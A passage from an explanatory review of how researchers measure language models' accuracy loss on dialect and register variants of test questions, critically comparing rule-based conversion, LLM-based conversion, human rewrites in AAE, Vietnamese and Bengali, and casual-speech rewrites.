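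The speakers then rephrased or removed the bad changes, so there are two versions of the Indian English test. BERT, an early language model, scored 77.2 on the standard questions, 70.8 on the uncorrected Indian English ones and 72.3 on the corrected ones. The gap was 6.4 points before the corrections and 4.9 after. For Chicano English the gap was below one point in both versions, which is unsurprising because nearly four fifths of the questions had not changed.

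These checks covered the dialects very unevenly. Of the 72 speakers, 29 spoke Chicano English and 11 Indian English, but only one spoke urban AAE. None spoke Singapore English, the dialect that lowered BERT's CoQA score by far the most, to 61.5.

Most of that loss comes from unfamiliar wording, not from harder questions. The rules can also convert training data, which provides the target-trained score that is missing for most natural dialect text. After training on converted questions, BERT scored 74.7 on the Singapore English questions, so the source drop is 15.7 points and the target drop 13.2. However, the model trained on converted text may have learned patterns specific to the converter instead of the dialect. Training on converted text did raise BERT's score from 72.3 to 75.1 on the Indian English questions that speakers had corrected, but much of the wording in those questions still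 came from the same rules.

### Three question sets in six dialects

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE for a larger experiment in October 2025. They converted three sets of questions, BoolQ (yes/no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects from accounting to religion). They converted only the questions, leaving the answer options and any supporting passages in standard English. They compared the accuracy of Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on the original and converted versions.

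The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over all questions:

| Dialect | BoolQ questions changed | Gemma 2B, BoolQ | Mistral 7B, BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini, MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicano English | 39% | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Appalachian English | 61% | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| Southern English | 89% | −2.0 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
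| African American English | 97% | −3.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Indian English | over 99% | −3.2 | −4.2 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Singaporean English | over 99% | −4.8 | −5.6 | −3.1 | −2.8 |

Most of these losses are small. The reduction of up to 20% mentioned in the paper's abstract counts only questions that a model answered correctly in standard English. On SciQ, where all three models scored above 94% on the original questions, no dialect lowered a model's score by more than 2.6 points. Gemma 2B showed no consistent loss on MMLU, but its accuracy had little room to fall, since it got only 34% of the original questions right and guessing among four options would give 25%.

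The losses also roughly follow the share of questions that the rules changed. The ranking of dialects may therefore depend as much on how much Multi-VALUE alters the text for each dialect as on how well the models handle it.

The measured loss also depends on which questions are counted. In their main comparison, Pan and colleagues left questions that the conversion hadn't changed out of the dialect scores but kept them in the standard score. This gave GPT-4o-mini a loss of 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English. Over all questions it lost 0.7 points, which works out to about 1.2 points on the questions that changed. Nearly all of the rest of the 6.1 points comes from the selection, because the questions where a Chicano English feature could be used were harder in standard English too.

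Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B are small, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence about today's leading models. Pan and colleagues also did not reword the questions within standard English, so some of the smaller losses might be no larger than the effect of any unusual rewording.

### Testing one feature at a time

Rules let researchers switch on one dialect feature and leave everything else alone, which collections of natural text do not allow. Ziems and colleagues used VALUE to do this to MultiNLI sentence pairs that the model RoBERTa had classified correctly. Double negatives turned 6.9% of its correct answers into errors, compared with 4.2% for dropped auxiliaries and 2.9% for verbs without the standard endings. After a double negative, RoBERTa's most common error was to label a pair a contradiction when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second.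 The highest rate, 9.1% for sentences like "Can't nobody hear you", comes from one error in 11 pairs.

Pan and colleagues tested many more rules and applied each wherever possible. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on the 1,629 questions where existential *it* could be used, by 1.3 points on the 1,377 where *y'all* could be used, and by 1.0 point on the 5,911 where a form of "to be" could be dropped before a noun phrase.

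They then compared the loss from each of these three rules alone with the loss from all of a dialect's rules together. They used only questions to which the rule applied and which the model had answered correctly in standard English. Each rule alone produced at least 45% of the full loss, and between 64% and 85% in Appalachian, Southern and African American English.

According to the abstract, the three rules can explain most of the loss in several dialects, but each percentage holds only for the questions to which that rule applies. Existential *it* could be applied to about 5% of the questions, so a loss of 3.1 points there lowers accuracy over the whole collection by less than 0.2 points. The researchers also chose the three rules partly because they lowered accuracy the most. The finding is still useful to a developer, who could start with a few common constructions instead of a whole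 dialect.

Some of the converted questions are plausible AAE. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" when asked whether there is a difference between a maid of honour and a chief bridesmaid, but "yes" when the question began "is it a difference". Other conversions are strange. "Can you drive with a beer in texas" became "can y'all drive with a beer in texas", although the original "you" means anyone and *y'all* normally addresses a group. A converted statistics problem begins "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval", and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer from the correct 1.88 to 1.96, the familiar value for a 95% interval. It is hard to call that mistake a failure to understand Southern English.

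Several rules applied together can have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Pan and colleagues used 4,452 questions that could take three features of Singapore English: missing prepositions, a missing "to be" before a noun phrase, and "one" at the end of a relative clause. Separately, the three rules lowered scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 points. Together they lowered scores by 2.0 points, compared with a sum of 1.2. If that holds generally, a converter that puts too many features into a sentence will exaggerate the gap more than proportionally. But among questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English, omitting prepositions and "to be" together lowered scores by less than the sum of the two separate losses, so the pattern depends on which questions one counts.

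### Conversion by language models

Writing 189 rules by hand takes a lot of work, and a rule cannot adapt to its context. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues kept the eWAVE features but replaced the rules with written instructions. GPT-4 wrote a guideline for each feature, explaining how to decide whether the feature can be used in a sentence and how to make the change. Gemma 2 27B then applied the guidelines one after another in random order, and Llama 3.3 70B rejected any step that seemed to change the meaning.

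The researchers converted six tests into 38 varieties of English and ran seven models on them. Only 18 of the varieties are dialects. The other 20 imitate learners of English with ten different first languages, each at two proficiency levels. Their features come from learners' essays and a grammar profile instead of eWAVE.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 46.3 points, comes from the learner varieties. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.1% on the original WinoGrande, a test in which a model decides which of two people or things fits a blank in a sentence. It averaged 44.8% on the ten beginner varieties, while guessing would give about 50%. Misunderstanding alone would not normally push a model below chance, so the score suggests that many converted items no longer had the right answer attached, or that the scoring program failed to recognize the model's answers.

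The dialect losses were much smaller. On AAE, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.7 points on MMLU, 1.1 on the mathematics test GSM8K and 10.1 on WinoGrande. The MMLU loss is close to the 1.8 points that GPT-4o-mini lost in Pan and colleagues' experiment. WinoGrande is the outlier for every model. The converter also changed it the most, applying an average of 3.2 dialect features per item, compared with 1.8 on MMLU. WinoGrande items depend on one or two small clues, which a change of pronoun or preposition could destroy.

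Lee and colleagues did not ask dialect speakers to check the dialect conversions. Three graduate students, chosen for their knowledge of English grammar, judged whether 150 outputs from six candidate converters followed the guideline and kept the meaning. They accepted 88% of the outputs, including 23 of the 25 from the model that the researchers used. This check measured adherence to the guideline, and one example of a correctly executed conversion begins "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank". In a separate check, the model that compares meanings had a precision of 83.6%, so about one in six of the changes it let through altered the meaning. That error rate is high for a test on which dialect lowers scores by one or two points.

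*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gave the language model more freedom to change vocabulary and phrasing as well as grammar. It showed GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each of five dialects (African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English) and asked the model to rewrite items from 12 tests. It then discarded every rewrite that shared too many word sequences with the original. This filter raises the density of dialect by design, since it removes the items that a speaker would put in nearly standard English.

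Gupta and colleagues report that native speakers rated 120 of the rewrites, with average scores of at least 6.02 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. This is better evidence than a check by outsiders, but the sample is small for a benchmark that started from about 8,400 items per dialect. Language models, including GPT-4o, which had written the rewrites, compared them with Multi-VALUE's versions and chose the rewrites at least 74% of the time.

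The abstract states that models consistently do worse on the dialects, but the results are less tidy. Here are some of DeepSeek-V3's scores for AAE, in percent, with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

| Test | Standard | AAE | Standard, with reasoning | AAE, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 89.5 | 60.9 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 91.0 |
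| WSC (pronouns) | 81.7 | 54.8 | 88.4 | 51.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.0 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 85.9 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 86.5 |

AAE is very unlikely to have caused the 12-point gain on programming tasks, and it does not easily explain why scores fell by 29 points on one mathematics test but by 1.4 on the other. Differences in which items survived the filter, or in how the scoring program read the answers, may partly explain these results. Accuracy on the pronoun test fell to around chance, as it did on WinoGrande with a different converter. Before attributing such a drop to dialect, researchers would need to check that people can still solve the converted items.

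### When no dialect text exists

Sometimes conversion is the only practical option. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether programs that detect disinformation also work on dialect text. It reports that no existing dataset contains disinformation that people wrote in a dialect other than standard English. The researchers built a benchmark of about 195,000 texts by using Multi-VALUE to convert nine existing collections into 50 dialects.

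The researchers tested 16 detectors. Most of those trained on standard English lost between 1.4 and 3.6 F1 points on texts by human writers, while detection of AI-written disinformation stayed stable or improved. One detector gained 11.4 points on the human texts, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch between its original training on tweets about COVID-19 and the news in the test. General-purpose language models without special training did far worse, though some of them often failed to give a usable answer.

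DIA-HARM has the weakest validation of these benchmarks. Lucas and colleagues cite an acceptance rate of more than 95% among native speakers for Multi-VALUE, but the speakers in that study covered ten dialects and about half of the rules. They used only automatic checks for their own texts. One of these combines a language model's judgement with a search of eWAVE to measure whether the features in a text fit the intended dialect. The average score was 0.20 out of 1 for human-written texts and 0.10 for AI-written ones. Since Multi-VALUE is supposed to insert only features that eWAVE lists for the dialect, either the conversion or the check must work badly. The paper's examples include "Our democracys are" and "that most worst place".

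Auditors of commercial chatbots also lack suitable dialect text. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, set out five steps: choose a chatbot, collect realistic requests, convert them into dialects, send them to the chatbot, and compare the quality of the replies. They consider requests from dialect speakers the best material, but these are hard to get. An outside auditor can usually only send messages to the chatbot, not read the company's logs. Recruiting speakers is expensive, and existing dialect text seldom contains questions about specific products, such as a particular jacket. Automatic conversion lets the auditor start from questions that suit the chatbot.

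Harvey and colleagues used machine conversion to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They converted Amazon's published example questions into five dialects with Multi-VALUE, then made each version progressively less formal by removing capitals, then punctuation, and finally adding typos. The resulting 720 prompts let them measure the effect of dialect separately from that of careless typing. Responses to AAE, Indian English and Singapore English were wrong significantly more often than responses to standard English.

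The clearest result came from leaving out the verb "to be". When a product question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 (6%) wrong. When the verb was missing ("This jacket machine washable?"), it got 25 of 36 (69%) wrong, and searched for other products instead of answering. The numbers are small, and many of the prompts are variants of the same few questions, but the difference is too large to blame on awkward phrasing. Both AAE speakers and people in a hurry could plausibly type the question without the verb.

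The auditors still had to intervene by hand. Many Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, and the auditors kept these as valid Chicano English. Some Appalachian prompts changed so much that they seemed to lose their meaning, so the auditors discarded them and ran the converter again. Despite these problems, they advise against using language models for the conversion, citing evidence that the models exaggerate dialect features and imitate social groups the way outsiders do.

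### How much dialect belongs in a sentence

Researchers who use the same converter disagree about the direction of its error. In the Multi-VALUE paper, Ziems and colleagues treat a model's score on converted text as a lower bound, so the real gap should be smaller than measured. Lucas and colleagues call their measured losses a lower bound, so they expect the real gap to be larger. Pan and colleagues also suspect that the measured gap is too small, partly because another team found larger losses on human-written AAE.

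The density of dialect features in converted text probably widens the measured gap. Multi-VALUE applies a pervasive feature at every opportunity, but most features are optional for speakers. Someone who drops "is" half the time will drop it three times in a row only one time in eight. In Pan and colleagues' data, 97% of the BoolQ questions contained at least one AAE change, while many of De Timmerman and colleagues' excerpts from real AAE conversations contained none of the five features they looked for. The comparison is loose because Multi-VALUE has far more than five AAE rules. Density also depends on which features eWAVE lists for each dialect. Harvey and colleagues count 76 features for Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive, but 32 for Chicano English, only one of them pervasive.

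The rules probably make the measured gap smaller by leaving out some features of dialect. Multi-VALUE does not change vocabulary, and in VALUE's test on MultiNLI, word and spelling changes caused new errors in 5.9% of cases, more than dropped auxiliaries did. Some of those errors may come from bad word pairs. But real dialect writing also differs in idioms, spelling and the way people organize what they want to say, and sentence-by-sentence grammar rules don't reproduce these differences.

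How much these errors matter depends on the purpose. An auditor checking whether a chatbot can handle a missing "is" needs grammatical sentences, but not a realistic density of dialect features. Estimating how much worse the chatbot serves AAE speakers requires realistic density and vocabulary, but the formula takes density from a rating scale and leaves out vocabulary.

Conversion can also mix registers. The entries in eWAVE come largely from interviews, so they describe speech, while the tests consist of exam questions, encyclopedia passages and news. In one DIA-HARM example, "will join forces" becomes "finna join forces". *Finna* is ordinary AAE for something about to happen, but "join forces" is news language, and few AAE speakers would combine the two.

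## Having dialect speakers rewrite a test

Researchers can pay speakers of a dialect to rewrite a test instead of converting it by machine. Speakers can change vocabulary and idiom as well as grammar, and they know when a feature would sound wrong. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used this method for African American English (AAE). Its benchmark, ReDial, pairs standard English and AAE versions of 1,216 items from seven existing tests of programming, logic, mathematics and planning.

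Thirteen people who described themselves as proficient AAE speakers rewrote the test, with one writer per item. Those who rewrote the programming tasks also had a background in computer science. The researchers asked for text that would sound natural to speakers of the writers' dialect. Writers could add or remove filler words but could not change numbers, units, names or code. The editing form was prefilled with the standard text and blocked copying and pasting, which made it harder to use a chatbot.

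A second AAE speaker read each rewrite and edited whatever sounded unnatural. People who do not speak AAE checked for missing information, and GPT-4o then judged three times whether the rewrite was a valid paraphrase. The researchers rechecked every item that GPT-4o rejected all three times and sent the faulty ones back to the writers. People who don't speak a dialect can confirm that all the numbers are still there, but they may not notice that a rewrite has changed how the numbers relate to each other.

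The writers were a narrow group. Of the 11 who gave personal details, nine were men, and all were between 23 and 35 and had a university degree. A data vendor recruited the writers, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully control the recruitment.

### What the models lost

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024. When the models received the items without further instructions, they solved these shares on average:

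| Task | Source tests | Items | Standard | AAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | HumanEval, MBPP | 314 | 0.632 | 0.563 |
| Logic | LogicBench, FOLIO | 362 | 0.622 | 0.564 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, SVAMP | 300 | 0.768 | 0.706 |
| Planning | AsyncHow | 240 | 0.302 | 0.212 |
| All | | 1,216 | 0.597 | 0.529 |

(The paper's summary tables exchange the headings for logic and mathematics. The task averages add up to the overall average only with the headings swapped back, and the separate results for each test agree with this.)

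GPT-4o's score fell from 0.832 to 0.716, mostly because of the planning task. When the model was told to reason step by step, the score fell only from 0.826 to 0.784. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest scores on both versions, 0.892 and 0.866. More than half of its loss came from LogicBench, where it dropped from 0.810 to 0.715. On the two programming tests together, it did slightly better in AAE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.865 to 0.810. Llama-3-8B was the only model without a statistically significant loss, but it solved fewer than half of the items in either version.

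These losses are mostly larger than those from machine conversion. GPT-4o-mini lost 1.8 points on MMLU when Pan and colleagues used rules to convert the questions into AAE. But the two studies used different questions and models, so the comparison can't show that human rewriting caused the larger losses.

### Typing errors, grammar rules and restated questions

Lin and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why the models did worse on the AAE versions.

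The first tested whether any text as hard to predict as the AAE versions would lower a model's score by the same amount. Llama-3.1-70B had an average perplexity of 9.4 on the standard versions and 17.5 on the AAE versions, and Phi-3-Medium had 5.9 and 12.5. The researchers replaced, deleted and added characters and words in the standard versions until their perplexity was higher than that of the AAE versions. Both models still did better on the garbled standard text than on AAE text of similar perplexity. The smaller Phi-3-Mini did not show this difference.

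High perplexity alone therefore does not explain the loss for the two larger models. But equal perplexity does not mean two texts are equally hard to understand. A few typing errors can raise average perplexity sharply while leaving the question easy to follow, whereas a dialect rewrite may change every sentence.

In the second experiment, the researchers applied Multi-VALUE's AAE rules to the standard versions at different densities. Scores generally fell as the density rose, so AAE grammar seems to cause some of the loss. But even at full density, which has more AAE grammar than most speakers would use, most models lost much less than they did on the human rewrites of the same items. (Phi-3-Mini was again the exception and lost more from the rules.) The result for most models counts against the disputed claim that converters exaggerate the dialect gap.

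The speakers must have added something that the rules lack. To find out what, Lin and colleagues calculated which words and symbols best distinguish the two versions. The top five were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". They traced "up" to phrases such as "wrap it up", which speakers used where the standard text has "encode the answer". GPT-4o's performance tended to drop more on items with more of these five features. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.26 for a list of 12 well-known AAE features. The researchers conclude that models have trouble with the conversational habits of AAE as well as its grammar.

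That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The two correlations are close, and longer items contain more of almost any word, so the results may partly reflect which of the seven tests an item came from. Also, "wrap it up" comes from the instructions for formatting the answer, not from the problem itself.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the models to restate each question in standard English before answering it. This generally raised scores on both versions, but AAE scores with the instruction were still lower than standard English scores without it. A user therefore can't close the gap just by asking for a translation first, and the longer replies cost more. The experiment doesn't show whether the models misunderstood the AAE or the AAE rewrite had lost information from the original question, because translating can't restore missing information.

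None of the three experiments separates the effect of AAE from the effect of having a person rewrite an item. The researchers could have asked writers to rewrite the same items in casual standard English, with the same freedom to add fillers and reword instructions. The drop in performance on those versions would have shown how much of the gap comes from rewriting and informality.

### What else a rewrite changes

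Some of ReDial's printed examples contain changes that have nothing to do with dialect. Lin and colleagues present one as a reasoning failure by GPT-4o. In the AAE text, a man sells "4 fewer boxes of apple pie" on Saturday than on Sunday. On Sunday he sells five more boxes of gingerbread than on Saturday "and 15 more boxes of apple pie". The difference in apple pies cannot be both 4 and 15. The researchers fault GPT-4o for treating 15 as the difference between the two days, but that is the sentence's natural reading. The standard version probably had 15 boxes of apple pie on Sunday. If so, adding "more" made the problem impossible to solve in any dialect.

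Another example asks how many more movies than books "is there gon be" in a series "if you read 19 books and watched 61 movies". The correct answer depends only on how many books and movies the series has. GPT-4o was distracted by the numbers read and watched in the AAE version but not in the standard one. But "gon be" and "if" make it sound as though reading and watching could change the answer. The standard English "How many will there be if you read 19 books" would be just as confusing.

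The writers also rewrote the instructions, so a model can lose points for misreading them even when it understands the problem. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement rather than an instruction to use that name. The automatic tests call the function by name, so an otherwise correct program fails if its function is named differently. This might explain why Phi-3-Small fell from 0.633 to 0.167 on MBPP, a much larger loss than on mathematics or logic. AAE speakers do get worse service from a chatbot that ignores their instructions, but the cause is not a failure to reason in AAE.

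Rewording the instructions can also raise scores. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.680 on the standard version of GSM8K and 0.920 on the AAE version. It's more likely that the model handled the answer format better with the reworded instructions than that AAE made school mathematics so much easier.

Most of the printed rewrites are much more casual than the originals. One mathematics problem opens with "Bet, so here's whatsup", and a programming task includes "feel me?" in its description. Many AAE speakers would probably not write this way when asking a chatbot for help with a logic problem. People asked to demonstrate a dialect have a reason to use more of its features than usual. Other speakers who check the rewrites may not remove the excess if each sentence sounds possible by itself.

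Some rewrites may also use AAE features incorrectly. One question reads "How much money John be missin' if he got $50", where the standard version has "is John missing". Habitual *be* does not fit a single current shortage, though the writer may have meant a shortened "would be", which AAE allows. The rewrites also contain ordinary errors, such as "tehn" for "then" and "outta" where the writer apparently meant "oughta". These errors appear only in the AAE versions.

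Rewriting can make an item easier too. In the programming task with "feel me?", the standard version lists two sample inputs with their outputs. The AAE writer added an explanation of each output, which gives the model more information about what the program should do.

Having AAE speakers solve both versions would be a good test of how much these changes matter. If they did equally well on both, the rewrites would have kept the information people need, and the models' losses would be harder to blame on faulty items. If the speakers also lost three points, faulty items might explain o1's loss of 2.6 points. Lin and colleagues report no human accuracy on either version. Their reviewers judged whether the text sounded natural and was complete, which is easier than solving the problems and would not necessarily expose a contradiction like the one about apple pies.

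Another option is to start with AAE that people wrote for their own purposes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) notes that ReDial's AAE does not occur naturally. It instead uses 17,479 AAE tweets, which a Gemini model translated into standard English. Any translation faults will then be mostly in the standard English versions. But a tweet has no correct answer, so this method can't produce a test of mathematics or logic.

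### A rerun with newer models

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a repaired version of ReDial on eight newer or smaller models. The table shows accuracy in percent with step-by-step reasoning, and the loss in points with and without it:

| Model | Standard | AAE | Loss with reasoning | Loss without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
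| Qwen 3 27B | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Every model did worse on the AAE versions in both settings. The average loss was about 3.4 points, half the 6.8-point loss in the original study. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Mini are the newest models in any of the human-rewrite tests described here, so the evidence does not cover models released since September 2026.

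The repairs make the size of the gap uncertain. Yang removed 16 duplicate items, which left 1,200. ReDial's builders had replaced function names automatically, which turned some programming tasks into nonsense. For example, "newman conway sequence" became "newman conway python_function". Yang restored the original wording, corrected capital letters in LogicBench, had GPT-5 Mini fix the grammar of the SVAMP questions, and tidied the wording and layout of the planning tasks. When ReDial differed from one of the seven source tests, Yang generally used the source.

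That last rule can correct only the standard versions, because the source tests contain only standard English. Yang does not say whether the AAE versions were similarly corrected. If they were not, the rerun compares cleaned standard text with AAE text that still contains slips like "tehn", which would widen the gap. The standard items are also public, so a model may have memorised some of them, and restoring their original wording could make this problem worse.

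GPT-5.5's 3.1-point gap is a net loss of 37 items out of 1,200. A few dozen faulty rewrites could therefore account for all of it. Nobody has published a count of faulty items in ReDial, so it is unclear whether the true gap is closer to three points or to zero.

Llama 3.1 70B took part in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 4.9 points lower in AAE than in standard English in the original study and 4.4 points lower in the rerun. Without it, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 2.9. Planning explains much of that change. In the original study, the model solved 39% of the standard planning tasks and 11% of the AAE ones. Yang required answers in seconds, which made the task so hard that the model solved fewer than 1% in either version, so its score could hardly drop in AAE. The rerun also did not reproduce the odd result in mathematics, where the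 model had scored 12.7 points higher in AAE over both tests. In the rerun, it scored 7.6 points lower.

### Does the splitting of words cause the gap?

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer forms are split into several. In Yang's example, "building" might be one token and "buildin'" three. Across the tokenizers Yang compared, AAE tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than standard rewrites of the same tweets. Researchers often assume that this extra splitting makes models do worse on dialect text.

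To test the assumption, Yang gave nine open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the ReDial items one character at a time. The models themselves did not change. With single characters, neither version has an advantage from familiar whole-word tokens, so the gap should shrink if the usual splitting causes it. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant change overall. The models also remained less certain about what came next in AAE text. This was true of 93% of the pairs with either way of splitting. (In the introduction, Yang writes that character-level splitting narrows the gap on the input side, but the detailed results do not support this.)

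The way a tokenizer splits words when someone uses the model therefore explains little of the gap. Yang concludes that at least part of the cause lies in what the models learned. This is a reasonable inference, but the models had learned from text split in the usual way, so fragmented words might still have made AAE harder to learn. Testing that would require training models on characters from the start. Changing the tokenizer would also not remove a gap caused by faulty rewrites.

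Yang also found that a simple classifier could detect the AAE versions from a model's internal state just before it answered. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time when the text was split into normal tokens and at least 86% when it was split into single characters. But the classifier could succeed even if the internal state reflected only an opening like "Aight", so the result does not show that dialect grammar influenced the answers.

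Yang also calculated each text's gradient, which describes how training on that text would change the model's parameters. If a model treated the AAE and standard versions of an item as the same content, their gradients should be similar. The average similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for pairs of unrelated standard texts. Yang interprets this as a sign that models find AAE harder to learn from. However, standard text with alternating capital letters scored even lower, at 0.29, although its content was identical. The measure responds strongly to surface form, and it's unclear how much it helps explain why models get answers wrong.

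Yang also repeated the comparison with typing errors. On average, the AAE versions lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while machine translation and several kinds of character noise lowered it by at most 1.2. This agrees with the result for the larger models in the original study. However, one condition casts doubt on the comparison because it deleted 15% of all characters at random, which should have removed many digits from the mathematics and planning problems and made them unsolvable. If that hardly affected accuracy, the models may already have been guessing on many items.

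### Rewrites in Vietnamese and Bengali

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of dialect from those of rewriting. Native speakers or long-term residents of six regions rewrote the same 400 items, for a total of 2,400 rewrites. The items test emotion recognition, inference between sentences, and two kinds of reading comprehension. The northern writers followed the same process as the others but had much less dialect to add, because standard written Vietnamese is close to the northern variety. If rewriting itself caused most of the drop in scores, scores should have fallen on the northern versions too.

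The table gives the perplexity of each set of rewrites relative to the standard text, measured with a small Qwen model, and the loss in points, where a negative number means a gain.

| Region | Relative perplexity | Mean loss, ten models | Loss, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Southern | 1.49 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| South-Central | 1.90 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| North-Central I (Thanh Hoa) | 1.91 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
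| North-Central II (Nghe An to Ha Tinh) | 2.73 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| North-Central III (Quang Binh to Hue) | 3.33 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

The northern rewrites did not lower the average score, while those from North-Central III lowered it by 6.2 points. This difference is better evidence for an effect of dialect than ReDial provides. The control is imperfect, because a writer who changes more words has more chances to change the meaning. The losses follow perplexity closely, so there is less reason here than in ReDial to look for a cause beyond unfamiliar wording.

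Tran and colleagues avoided some of ReDial's other problems. They kept the task instructions the same for every version and had writers change only part of each item. In one of the reading tests, for example, the question is in dialect but the passage and correct answer remain in standard Vietnamese. This is realistic because people may well ask about a standard text in their own dialect. The rewrites are also about as long as the originals, with an average length ratio of 0.99, so the writers cannot have added much filler.

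The quality ratings are less reassuring. Two reviewers checked each of the 2,400 rewrites, and their ratings show that 72.1% fully preserved the meaning, 21.4% partly preserved it and 6.5% did not. Only 58.4% received full marks for sounding like authentic dialect. The average loss over all models and regions was 2.8 points, and the 6.5% with a changed meaning could have caused a good part of that loss if they remained in the test. Tran and colleagues report no human accuracy on the rewritten items either.

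They also chose items with many words likely to differ between regions, which probably makes the losses larger than they would be on ordinary text. The results depend heavily on small models, since nine of the ten have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The tenth, GPT-4o, lost an average of about 1.0 point. Even its largest loss, 2.0 points on the southern rewrites, is only about eight items out of 400 and could easily be due to chance.

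A Bengali study covers more dialects but is weaker as a parallel test. For *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 400 questions in standard Bengali and produced versions in nine dialects. For most dialects, Gemma 3 27B made a first draft by imitating existing pairs of standard and dialect sentences, and native speakers corrected every draft. People translated the questions for dialects that the system didn't support. Correcting drafts takes less work than rewriting everything by hand, but an editor may leave in wording that is acceptable but not what a speaker would have chosen.

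The 19 models had to answer in standard Bengali. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer to a dialect question with the same model's answer to the standard Bengali version, and people reviewed the cases in which Gemini's confidence was low. The average score was 7.68 out of 10 for the Tangail dialect, which is close to standard Bengali, and 5.44 for the Chittagong dialect, which is very different.

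The ranking of dialects is plausible, but the scores do not measure lost accuracy. The questions have no fixed answer key, and Sami and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well by answering both versions equally badly. They also did not compare answers to two standard wordings of the same question, so we cannot tell how far below 10 a score would fall from rewording alone. An answer mostly in another script received zero, so some low scores may come from models that understood the question but answered in English.

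Two other Bengali datasets address parts of this problem. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) uses questions about images, keeping the image the same while changing the question from standard Bengali to one of five dialects. Accuracy was significantly lower in the dialects. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) contains 6,000 utterances from five dialects, each with a standard Bengali version and a version in Roman letters. The Roman spelling severely lowered the scores of all the models tested. So if the writers of a parallel test switch to Roman letters when they switch to dialect, the measured gap will include the effect of the alphabet.

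## Changing the register of a test

A parallel test can also keep the dialect the same and change the register. Researchers take a question with a known answer, rewrite it, for instance as a spoken request or a text message, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

The rewriter needs strict rules to keep the answer fixed. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a test about women's health, lets a rewrite change the wording, directness, hedging and emotional tone, but not the clinical evidence or the type of concern. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses medical questions and answers in four registers, and a rewrite fails if it corrects a false answer or softens it with advice to see a doctor.

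Even a rewrite that follows these rules usually changes more than the register. Casual speakers use more words than people writing exam questions, run their sentences together, and may ask the question before giving the facts. A polite request may only hint at what the person wants. If a model does worse on the new version, any of these differences could be the cause.

### Typed and spoken questions

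Hu, Segura and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (August 2026). They ran five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on six tests. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote each question as casual speech and as a prepared talk. One mathematics problem opens with "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week", which became "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper, you know" in the casual version.

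The researchers set targets for fillers such as "um" at about 5% of words for casual speech, based on podcasts, and 1.5% for prepared speech, based on recorded talks. The casual versions averaged about 8 fillers in 69 words, or 12%, well above the 5% target. They were also 66% longer than the originals, with far fewer full stops and far more commas.

The table shows the average loss in percentage points on four of the tests, where a negative number means a gain. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and the other two are multiple choice.

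| Version of the question | GSM8K | HumanEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual speech | 5.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
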